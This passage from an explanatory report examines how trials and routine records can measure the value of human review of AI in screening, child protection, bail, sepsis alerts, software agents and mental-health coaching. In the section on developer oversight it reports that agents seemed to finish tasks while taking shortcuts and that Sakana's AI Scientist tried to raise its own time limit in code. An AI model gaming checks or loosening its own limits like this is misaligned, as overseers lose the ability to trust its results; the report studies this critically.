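If the same pharmacist handles orders in both groups, habits from one can carry over to the other. A pharmacist who must record a dose before seeing the draft might start doing so for every order. A cluster-randomised trial avoids this by assigning whole wards, or all of one pharmacist's orders, to the same group. Such a trial must be larger, and with only a few wards the groups may differ by chance from the start. Five of the six randomised trials that Jain and colleagues reviewed were cluster-randomised.

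In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts with the old arrangement and switches to the new one on a randomly chosen date. Twelve wards might switch two at a time over six months. This suits an organisation that has already decided to release the system everywhere but can't do it all at once. But more of the later orders come from the new arrangement, so a winter outbreak or an update to the AI could be mistaken for an effect of the review. Analysts have to estimate such changes from the wards that have not yet switched. Sánchez cites a stepped-wedge trial of AI in acute stroke care at four stroke centres. If four centres switch one at a time, there are only 24 possible sequences, which limits how much randomisation can help.

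### Counting harm in the same way in both groups

If a hospital counts the errors that staff report, the group with more review may look more dangerous only because reviewers record more of its errors. Researchers have to search for harm in the same way in both groups, for instance by checking every patient's later blood tests and admissions.

Someone then has to decide whether a wrong dose caused each injury, and that person may expect the new system to do well or badly. Under blinded outcome assessment, the people who judge the injuries do not know which group each patient was in. In the hospital, this would mean removing the AI's draft and the pharmacist's comments from each file before two outside doctors read it.

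### When nobody can go without review

The most direct test of human review requires a comparison group without it, which is often unacceptable. For example, a hospital can't give patients unchecked doses from a new AI to find out how many the doses harm.

A randomised trial could add a second review instead of withholding the first. A pharmacist would approve every medication order as usual, and a random half would also go to a second pharmacist. If harm is barely lower in that half, the first pharmacist may already catch most errors, or both may miss the same ones. The trial measures what a second reviewer adds, which may be much less than what the first adds.

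The hospital could also remove approval only from orders where a mistake would do little damage. The trial's result would then apply only to those orders, where approval matters least.

A trial can also let the AI's draft order go through on the computer but stop it before the drug leaves the pharmacy. An independent pharmacist checks every order at that point, whether or not another pharmacist has already approved it, and the trial counts the wrong doses that would have reached a patient. This protects patients, but the trial must then judge which errors would have caused injuries instead of measuring injuries directly. The first pharmacist may also check less carefully if they know about the later check.

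Any of these trials can include an interim analysis, in which an independent committee reviews the results partway through and stops the trial if one group is coming to harm. Where the law requires a person to decide, researchers can still learn something about the AI alone from the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed.

### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomised about 106,000 women in Sweden's screening programme. Half received the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram.

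Sánchez brings together the trial's three published analyses. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. They also did 44 per cent less reading, or about 1.1 readings per woman instead of the standard two.

Detecting more cancers does not necessarily reduce harm, because some cancers found at screening would never have made the woman ill. MASAI therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. Radiologists missed some of these at screening, while others grew after the scan. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading, or roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers.

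For this outcome, the researchers ran a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new arrangement is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This suits a change that saves work, since an organisation may accept it even if outcomes stay about the same. The rate of interval cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end fell within the margin, so AI-supported reading passed. The true rate could still be anywhere from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher than under standard reading.

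Running a trial carelessly can help a new procedure pass a non-inferiority test. If radiologists in MASAI's AI group had ignored the procedure and kept reading every mammogram twice, the two groups would have become more alike, and the procedure would have looked safe even though no one had used it. The large fall in reading work suggests that this did not happen.

An interim analysis after 80,033 women had joined the trial helped protect those whose mammograms had fewer readers. By then, AI-supported reading had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading 5.1, enough to show that detection had not dropped.

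MASAI is good evidence that a programme can replace much of its second reading with AI. It is much weaker evidence about what the remaining radiologists contributed, because the comparison group had two radiologists without AI and there was no group in which the AI decided alone. Perhaps the AI would have found all 6.4 cancers per 1,000 without help, in which case the radiologists added nothing to detection, although they may have spared healthy women a recall. Or it might have found only 5.5, and the radiologists the rest. The results fit either account. The trial also had no group in which one radiologist read without AI, so it can't show how much the second reader contributed before.

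A follow-up trial could randomise women whose mammograms the AI scores as low risk to have them read by one reader or none. Comparing interval cancers between the two groups would directly test whether the reader reduces harm. The trial would have to be very large, since few of the women would have cancer.

None of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would have done no harm) or deaths from breast cancer. The two trials of AI in colonoscopy that Sánchez describes measured only an even earlier outcome, the number of patients in whom doctors found a growth.

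### Risk scores in child protection

In MASAI, an AI took over part of the radiologists' work, whereas *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied social workers who kept every decision and received a risk score as advice. In a large county in Colorado, teams of about five meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. They have a few minutes for each report and investigate about 30 per cent. The algorithm rated each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection services and did not use the new allegation.

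The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills randomised households, so siblings were in the same group and stayed there if someone reported the family again. Teams could see the scores for one group but not the other. Each team dealt with both groups, so an unusually good team could not favour either. However, workers might have applied what they learned from the scores to families whose scores they could not see, which would have hidden part of the effect. Grimon and Mills looked for such spillovers and found none, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule them out.

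The trial measured harm by counting six kinds of hospital visit that researchers associate with maltreatment, using records from the whole state. The score was available only in the team meetings, so knowing a child's group is unlikely to have affected what hospital staff wrote down. The count began 30 days after the first report, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer admissions for injuries, or about 34 fewer per 1,000 children (95 per cent interval: about 71 fewer to 3 more). All six kinds of visit were less frequent in this group, but no single difference was statistically significant. An index combining them was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not.

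Grimon and Mills registered the six outcomes before the trial, but not the main index that combined them. A simple count of the relevant visits gives a p-value of 0.100. Most of the other indices they tried gave results similar to the main one, and harm did not fall for families whose scores the workers tried and failed to open. This is encouraging evidence that the scores protected children, but it comes from one trial with a result near the threshold for statistical significance, and a repeat could easily find a smaller effect.

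Workers investigated about the same share of families as before, and children with high scores were hardly more likely to be investigated than those with low ones, but the workers chose different children. Among children with the highest score whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average without the score and 0.1 with it. Teams with the score also referred more often in their notes to changes over time and to who else was in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared workers from piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation. Researchers who measured only how often workers followed the score would have concluded that it made no difference.

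Showing or withholding a score tests what the score adds to the workers. To find out what the workers add to the score, the trial would have needed a group in which the algorithm decided alone, and the law ruled that out. Some allegations require an investigation whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how the algorithm would have done if it had picked the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. They used the group without scores and sorted its children by what the workers decided and what the algorithm would have decided:

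- Where the two agreed, the child's actual outcome stands.
- Where the workers investigated and the algorithm would not have, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This favours the algorithm.
- Where the algorithm would have investigated and the workers did not, they subtracted an assumed benefit of investigation from the harm that occurred, and tried a range of values for it.

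Workers with the score did better than this generous version of the algorithm unless an investigation prevents an implausibly large amount of harm. But the difference could be due to chance, so the comparison doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that people and algorithm together would outperform automation. Still, because the assumptions favour the algorithm, it is reasonable to guess that the workers were improving on it.

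### Bail decisions with missing outcomes

The law also kept the algorithm from deciding alone in the Dane County bail trial. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, presented preliminary data from this trial, which they described as the first randomised trial of the PSA. They saw hints that the PSA made decisions less harsh for women and stricter for men it rated as risky. Stricter decisions may be better or worse. The judge's error rate, which Ben-Michael and colleagues found unchanged overall, also did not change significantly for men or women separately.

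When the judge demands bail, nobody can observe what the arrestee would have done if released without it, but random assignment still lets researchers compare the judge's error rates.

Suppose each group contains 1,000 arrestees. These numbers are invented:

| | Judge alone | Judge with PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new offence | 600 | 598 |
| Released, new offence | 150 | 142 |
| Bail demanded | 250 | 260 |

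In each group, *N* people would commit no offence if released. *N* is unknown, but randomisation makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance. The judge alone demanded bail unnecessarily from *N* − 600 people, and the judge with the PSA from *N* − 598, so the PSA led to 2 more unnecessary demands for bail, whatever *N* is. It also led to 8 fewer releases that ended in an offence, for a net reduction of 6 errors. The trial can measure this change even though the judge's total number of errors is unknown.

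The calculation works only if the PSA affects arrestees through the judge's decision alone. If the judge told arrestees that an algorithm had rated them dangerous, some might behave differently, and *N* would no longer be the same in both groups. Earlier cases could also influence later ones, so the analysis covers only first arrests. The trial also had only one judge, and another might make better or worse use of the same score.

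Only the cases in which the judge and the PSA disagree matter for comparing the judge with the PSA alone. The judge decided 943 cases without seeing the PSA and disagreed with its recommendation in 284. In 195 of these, the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended bail, so what the person did next is on record. In the other 89, the judge demanded bail where the PSA recommended release, so what the person would have done if released is unknown.

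The trial can still establish that the judge was more accurate than the PSA about new violent offences, as a rough calculation shows. About 5 per cent of the 943 arrestees, or some 47, committed one. Assume, in the PSA's favour, that all 47 were among the 195 people the judge released against its recommendation. The PSA would then have been right about 47 of them and wrong about 148, so the judge would have made 101 more correct decisions. Even if the PSA was right about all 89 people whose behaviour on release is unknown, the judge would still lead by 12. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this more carefully, using both groups and allowing for chance, and reached the same result. The same method works for any algorithm that can produce a recommendation for each past case. They tried it on Llama 3, an openly available language model, which was also harsher and less accurate than the judge.

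The comparison so far gives an unnecessary demand for bail the same weight as a violent offence by someone the judge released. Ben-Michael and colleagues varied that weight and found the judge alone preferable to the PSA alone as long as an unnecessary demand for bail counted at least 0.35 times as much as a violent offence. For missed court dates, the judge alone was preferable only if an unnecessary demand counted at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. The comparison on court dates is therefore undecided at equal weights, although the paper's introduction reports the PSA as significantly worse on that outcome too.

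All of this concerns whether the judge predicted people's behaviour correctly, which is only indirectly related to harm. A judge may demand bail from someone who would indeed offend if released, but this prevents nothing if that person pays and offends anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their method considers only what would happen on release. An older method needs stronger assumptions, but it also considers what would happen under bail, so it separates the offences that bail could prevent from those it could not.

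### Staff support for a chatbot's users

Researchers can randomise the human part of an arrangement and still learn nothing about safety review. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 participants at two hospitals in western China. Most were patients, and the rest were carers. Before seeing a specialist, one group talked to PreA, a chatbot that asks about symptoms and writes a report for the specialist with possible diagnoses and tests. A second group used PreA with support from staff, and a third did not use it.

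Consultations took 3.14 minutes on average when patients had used PreA on their own, 3.17 with staff support and 4.41 without PreA. Specialists rated the reports 3.69 out of 5 for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.73 in the group without PreA. The lower rating was to be expected, because the reports in that group gave only the patient's age and sex.

The specialists did not know which PreA users had received staff support, which makes the comparison between users with and without it fairer. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of the main outcomes, and Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can operate autonomously. The lack of a significant difference does not by itself prove that the groups are equivalent, but based on the published averages, the difference in consultation time is within about 16 seconds either way, which is close enough for most purposes.

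The conclusion about autonomy holds for helping patients complete the conversation with PreA. Patients with staff support spent the same time on it as those without, about three and a half minutes, and exchanged the same number of messages. But helping someone use a chatbot is different from checking its report for a missed heart attack and correcting it before the specialist reads it. Even if the staff had noticed mistakes, consultation times and satisfaction scores would be a poor way to detect that.

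In both groups, a specialist also looked at PreA's report before the consultation, for 15 seconds on average, and then examined the patient. If a report suggested the wrong diagnosis, the specialist could catch it whether or not staff had supported the patient. The trial never removed this review, which mattered most for safety, so it can't show how often the review worked. In a later comparison, the specialists' notes contradicted PreA's reports in fewer than 6 per cent of cases, but many notes were blank on the point in question. The specialists may have agreed because PreA was right or because they had read its report first.

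The same hospitals could test safety review by having a nurse check and correct a random half of the reports. Researchers would then look for missed or delayed diagnoses over the next few months. Neither they nor the specialists would know which reports the nurse had checked.

### How many such trials there are

Two reviews from October 2026 counted studies of AI that advises clinicians in primary care. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* (Naye, Ouellet and colleagues, 2026) searched up to June 2025 and found 11 studies, 4 of them randomised. Jain and colleagues covered publications up to the end of 2025 and found 10 studies, 6 of them randomised. Some trials appear in both reviews, so the two reviews together contain at most eight randomised trials.

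Few of these trials measured harm. In the review by Naye and colleagues, only 2 of the 11 studies had specified a safety outcome in advance, and the safety reporting mostly covered technical faults and side effects that patients mentioned themselves. Jain and colleagues found two randomised trials with outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as symptoms or the ability to function. Neither showed a benefit from the AI, and in one, on muscle and joint pain, patients receiving usual care did better on a measure of function.

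The reviewers also disagree about how far to trust the trials. Naye and colleagues rated every randomised trial they found as having a high risk of bias, while Jain and colleagues rated theirs as raising only "some concerns", including trials that both teams assessed. Both teams searched only for primary care trials, so their counts exclude MASAI and all trials outside medicine.

These trials are scarce partly because they are expensive and the outcomes they measure are rare. Fosset and colleagues add that a trial may take several years from design to publication, and by then the hospital may be using another model. They also give the example of sepsis, whose accepted definition changed in 2016. Models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. They recommend trials that can adapt as the system changes.

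The objection that the AI may be updated during a trial is weaker when the trial tests the review step rather than the AI. If a hospital randomly assigns orders to review by one pharmacist or two and then updates the AI, the update reaches both groups on the same day, so the comparison between them stays fair. The result becomes an average over two versions of the AI, and the researchers can also report results for each version if there are enough cases. But if the new version makes errors of a kind that neither pharmacist can see, the old result no longer applies.

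A trial can also be useful without a recent model. The algorithm in the Colorado trial was a simple statistical formula fitted to reports from 2010 to 2014, and it still predicted harm to children a decade later.

With little extra effort, the existing trials could have recorded how clinicians responded to the AI. Naye and colleagues checked 11 studies for data on clinicians' agreement with the AI's advice, overrides and reliance, and none reported any of the three.

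## Observation of oversight after deployment

Once a system is in routine use, an organisation can record every approval and override at almost no extra cost and follow the same reviewers for years. Some problems take years to appear because reviewers lose skills or attention gradually. But these records rarely include a fair comparison group, and usually nobody has checked which outputs were right.

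### Approval rates

Suppose reviewers approve 950 of every 1,000 outputs. Very different arrangements can produce that figure:

| Per 1,000 outputs | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, careful reviewer | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor AI, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 10 | 40 | 190 |
| Excellent AI, overcautious reviewer | 10 | 6 | 44 | 4 |

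An inattentive reviewer might reject one output in 20 at random. An overcautious reviewer might catch a few errors but reject many more good outputs. If both approve 95 per cent of outputs, an organisation that knows only the approval rate cannot tell them apart.

Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. If approvals rise from 90 to 97 per cent over six months, the AI may have improved, the reviewers may have stopped reading, or staff may have started giving the AI easier work. Error reports have a similar weakness, because reviewers who stop noticing errors also stop reporting them.

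A second person who rechecks 50 randomly chosen approved outputs will find about 10 errors if the reviewer was inattentive, and probably none if the reviewer was careful or overcautious. Rechecking the rejected outputs would quickly distinguish the last two, because all of the careful reviewer's rejections were right and most of the overcautious reviewer's were wrong.

### Colonoscopy on days without AI

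Mitchell and colleagues recall an "irony of automation" that Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) looked for such a loss of skill at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the clinics installed an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the equipment switched the AI on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

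Before the doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). Afterward, when they worked without it, the figure was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and a fall remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex.

After installation, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients when they used the AI and 22.4 per cent when they did not. A clinic that looked only at this period would see higher detection with the AI, but the rate with the AI was lower than the rate in the months before installation. Both differences are small enough to be chance, but they show how much the choice of comparator can matter. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had already made the doctors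 in the control group worse at detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before.

The most serious objection to the Polish study is that other things changed at the same time. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors could have missed more adenomas. The number rose mainly because Poland's screening programme was suspended in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may also have differed from earlier ones in ways the researchers did not measure. Zhou notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which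 can strongly affect how many adenomas they find.

A comparison with clinics that had no AI would have helped. If detection at such clinics had fallen from 28 to 24 per cent over the same months, most of the six-point fall would have had a cause other than AI. It is also unclear how much the fall harmed patients, because the doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy in both periods.

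A Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors for longer and found no clear loss of skill. It measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they used an AI, while they used it and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found such a growth in 28.3 per cent of patients before the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterward. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after the AI's removal was about the same as before they used it.

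These results do not rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was gone, and others may have improved through practice, which could hide a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so the effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, it is closer to a lapse in attention than a lost skill, but patients examined during an AI outage would still be at risk.

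Doctors reviewing the AI's output need to find the growths it misses, but neither study measured how often they did. Lower detection without AI makes it more likely that they found fewer of these growths, but does not establish it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), one of several letters about the Polish study, proposes that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it. The study's researchers replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials should now establish whether the effect is real.

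### Alerts from a sepsis model

In the colonoscopy studies, the doctor examined the bowel whether or not the AI marked anything. With an alert system, staff may look closely only when an alert appears. Epic, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, also supplies a model that predicts sepsis. Sánchez cites an external validation by outside researchers in which the model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance.

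*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the model detected 33 per cent of sepsis cases and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. At those rates, for every 100 patients with an alert, 12 have sepsis, and about 24 patients without an alert also have it. Clinicians who review only the alerts cannot help those 24, however careful they are.

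The accuracy figures do not show what clinicians did with the alerts. A clinician who dismisses 88 of the 100 may have correctly identified every false alarm, or may have dismissed alerts at random, which would on average include 10 or 11 of the 12 patients with sepsis. To find out, a hospital would have to link each alert to the clinician's next action and to what happened to the patient. It would also need to know whether the clinician already suspected sepsis, since then the alert added nothing.

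Routine use may not reveal the problem. Sánchez observes that clinicians can recognise an output that contradicts what they see at the bedside, but that nobody using the sepsis model routinely had detected its drift across patients as a whole. A single missed case looks like bad luck, so the pattern becomes visible only when someone counts the missed cases.

A good result at one hospital is also weak evidence about another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across external validations. Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. It still raised many alerts, and a low proportion of them were correct.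 The paper recommends that each hospital validate the model locally and find ways to silence some of the alerts. Even with a better model, it is therefore still necessary to study how clinicians respond.

### Radiologists who chose when to use AI

Researchers can sometimes build a fair comparison from routine records if they plan for it before deployment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studied 461,818 women in Germany's breast screening programme. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could decide case by case whether to use a viewer with AI. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the system.

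The viewer labelled some scans as normal in the radiologist's worklist. If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert in the viewer prompted them to reconsider. The researchers put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists had used the viewer.

Because radiologists chose when to use the AI, the groups differed from the start. The AI rated 59.4 per cent of scans in the AI group as normal, compared with 53.3 per cent in the control group, and scans that look normal rarely contain cancer. This is confounding, where something that affects the choice to use AI also affects the outcome. Eisemann and colleagues could measure the difference between the groups because the software had rated every woman's scan, even when neither radiologist saw the rating.

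They corrected for it with overlap weighting. Suppose a pair of radiologists used the AI viewer for 90 out of 100 scans that the AI rated normal. Each of those 90 scans gets a weight of 0.1, and each of the other 10 gets 0.9, so each group has a total weight of 9. Repeating this for every pair of radiologists and every AI rating gives the two groups the same mix of pairs and ratings.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
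|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before weighting | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after weighting | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before weighting | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after weighting | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubled the apparent gain in detection, to 17.6 per cent (95 per cent interval 5.7 to 30.8). It also turned a clear increase in recalls into a slight decrease that could be due to chance. A hospital that published only the uncorrected figures would have reported that AI caused many unnecessary recalls.

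Weighting cannot correct for unrecorded factors, such as tiredness, which might have led radiologists to use the AI less. To look for such effects, Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis for a placebo intervention, for which the method should find no effect if it works. The estimated difference was 0.8 per cent, and they concluded that no confounding remained. But the interval around that estimate ran from −9.9 to 11.6 per cent, so a bias of 10 per cent, more than half the reported benefit, is still possible.

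More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, so overdiagnosis may account for part of the increase in detection. Invasive cancers increased by 7.8 per cent, which could be due to chance. Like the early results from the Swedish MASAI trial, the German study provides stronger evidence about detection than about harm.

The records also show what people and software each contributed. In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts about scans they had judged unsuspicious, and they accepted 1,077 (48 per cent). Doctors then diagnosed cancer in 204 of those women, although the other radiologist might have found some of the cancers anyway. Whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 alerts depends on how many of those women had cancer, which only later follow-up could show.

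Radiologists also found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans that the AI had rated normal, and recalled 1,905 women to find them. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read those scans, detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than in the control group, and there would have been 15 per cent fewer recalls. For these scans, human review found few cancers and produced many false alarms. But the calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as before, and they may read differently when they see only the harder ones. It also cannot include cancers that everyone missed.

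### Cars with a supervising driver

Partial driving automation steers the car within its lane and controls its speed. The driver is on the loop, and has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Most cars with such a system also have crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, which work even when the driver is steering.

Researchers can separate the effects of crash avoidance and partial automation by comparing versions of the same car model. Suppose that, for the same number of cars, those with neither technology have 100 insurance claims, those with only crash avoidance have 80, and those with both have 79. Comparing only the first and last figures would show a 21 per cent reduction, but not that nearly all of it was due to crash avoidance.

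The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, made comparisons of this kind with Nissan and BMW cars. In 2024 they reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, though they had found benefits from crash-avoidance features.

Such a result does not show how well drivers supervise. The automation might prevent some crashes while inattentive drivers cause others, leaving the total unchanged. Insurance claims are also a more reliable source for what equipment a car has than for whether the driver had switched it on. Measuring crashes per mile would not solve this, because drivers use the automation mostly on motorways, where crashes are less frequent anyway. There is also no comparison group of the same cars without a supervising driver.

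### How developers review agents

Software developers now supervise agents every day, often under time pressure. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use agents at work. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described four kinds of oversight. They restricted what the agent could do before it started, planned the work with it, watched it run, and reviewed the finished code.

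A log of approvals would miss much of this. A developer who spends 20 minutes correcting the agent's plan may then approve every command, which would produce the same log as someone who had read nothing.

Some of the developers interviewed also took a shortcut by treating passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues, who draw on the same interviews, add that developers assumed an agent would do what its plan described. Both shortcuts save time, but tests detect only the faults they cover. If the agent also wrote the tests, the same misunderstanding may affect both the code and the tests.

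Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these habits are or how many errors they let through. The researchers chose experienced, frequent users, and they expect less experienced people to have more difficulty. People may also describe their reviews as more careful than they are.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents on ordinary scientific tasks. Agents sometimes appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. The paper also describes tests of the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster. A reviewer who saw only the results could have approved them without knowing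 about this attempt.

Software companies can track what happens to code after it is approved. Developers sometimes revert, or undo, a change they had accepted, and the revert rate is closer to an outcome measure than the approval rate is. But developers also revert changes for reasons other than faults, such as a change of plans, and they do not revert changes whose faults nobody has found, so a careless team might have a low revert rate. Recent changes have had less time to cause trouble, so a fair count has to follow every change for the same period.

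Even a fair count needs a comparator. Suppose developers revert 2 per cent of changes written by agents and 3 per cent of those written by people. The agents may be better programmers, or developers may have given them easier tasks, much as the German radiologists used AI more often for normal scans. In either case, the difference in rates doesn't measure what the review contributed. A randomised trial of a second reviewer, like the one proposed for the pharmacist, would at least measure what extra review adds.

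### Monitoring AI coaching conversations

Some companies have stopped asking people to review every output. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coach that therapy clients use between sessions. Grow Therapy runs the coach and employs three of the paper's five authors, and a fourth advises the company. The paper covers 352,649 conversations over ten months.

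A separate language model checks the client's messages for signs of danger. If it detects a serious risk, such as suicidal intent, the software pauses the conversation, displays crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist. Another model scores every conversation for quality. Clinicians, who are on the loop, then review some of the conversations. They prioritize those with safety events or low scores, and also review a random sample of those the software did not flag.

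Clinicians found two problems that might not have been apparent from individual conversations. The safety check was sending clients with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the check's thresholds. The coach also tended to side with clients in disputes with other people, and more so as a conversation went on. The company reduced how much earlier conversation the coach could use, and the coach's quality scores for this problem improved.

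Clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations the software had flagged as in those it had not. This shows that the flags help direct attention, but not how many poor conversations they catch. Suppose 20 per cent of flagged and 5 per cent of unflagged conversations are poor. If the software flags 5 per cent of 10,000 conversations, it catches 100 poor ones and misses 475. If it flags 40 per cent, it catches 800 and misses 300, but clinicians have eight times as many flagged conversations to read.

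Scult and colleagues argue that reviewing every output could make the service less safe, because people struggle to stay alert for rare events. The deployment did not test this, since no group of clients had a clinician review every reply. The paper reports that clients' language became more positive in 61.9 per cent of conversations. A language model made that judgement, and clients might have felt better after writing in a diary too.

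The paper reports no measure of harm, such as suicide attempts or emergency admissions. Clients who came to harm after a conversation the software classified as safe might never have told the company. Grow Therapy could look for such cases by asking therapists about crises among all their clients, including those whose conversations the software never paused and those who never used the coach.

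## How well early studies predicted later results

Few organisations study the same human-AI arrangement several times with increasing rigour, so researchers can rarely check how well a first pilot predicted later results. Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, is an exception. In 2024 and 2025, it and its research partners studied a tool called AI Consult in a small audit, then in a large comparison of clinicians with and without it, and finally in a randomised trial that counted patients whose treatment failed.

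Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and no medical degree. The officer types notes into an electronic record, and AI Consult sends them to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which looks for gaps and mistakes. Because the AI checks the clinician, who makes every decision and can ignore the advice, the studies mainly measure what the AI adds to the clinician's work, although one also counted how often clinicians rejected bad advice.

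### No unsafe advice in 100 cases

Penda released the first version of its AI decision support tool in February 2024. Clinicians pressed a button when they wanted advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly selected cases, scoring each response from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one case had too little documentation to judge. The team found no unsafe advice, which gave Penda the confidence to develop the tool further.

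If none of 99 responses is unsafe, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, by the rule of three. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a larger review of the same version. Physicians examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them, or 7.8 per cent (95 per cent interval 6.5 to 9.3), more than twice that upper limit.

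If the true rate were 7.8 per cent, the audit would have had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding nothing, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The two teams probably judged the advice differently. The audit gave each response a single score, and a response with five good suggestions and one wrong drug might still earn a 4. The later physicians answered a separate question about harm and counted omitting a critical diagnosis as harm. They were also practising doctors hired for the task, whereas the auditors were Penda's own staff.

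The later physicians may have been too strict. They rated only 37 of the 115 recommendations as major concerns, and 10 of those ratings came from one physician. When the researchers reviewed the major concerns, they found that many were matters of judgement, often because the AI had endorsed a doubtful treatment that the clinician had already written down. If only the 37 counted as unsafe, the audit would have had about an 8 per cent chance of finding none. A finding of "no unsafe output" is therefore of little use unless a second team could apply the same definition of unsafe.

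The larger review also measured what clinicians did, which the audit had covered only in informal notes. Clinicians adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations fully or in part and did not act on the other 48, a catch rate of 42 per cent (interval 33 to 51). By the researchers' count, they acted on only 22 per cent of the beneficial ones. The count of 67 may overstate how often the AI misled clinicians, because when it endorsed a mistake already in the notes, the mistake would stay there even if the clinician never read the advice. Penda followed up the harmful cases and found no patient who had come to harm.

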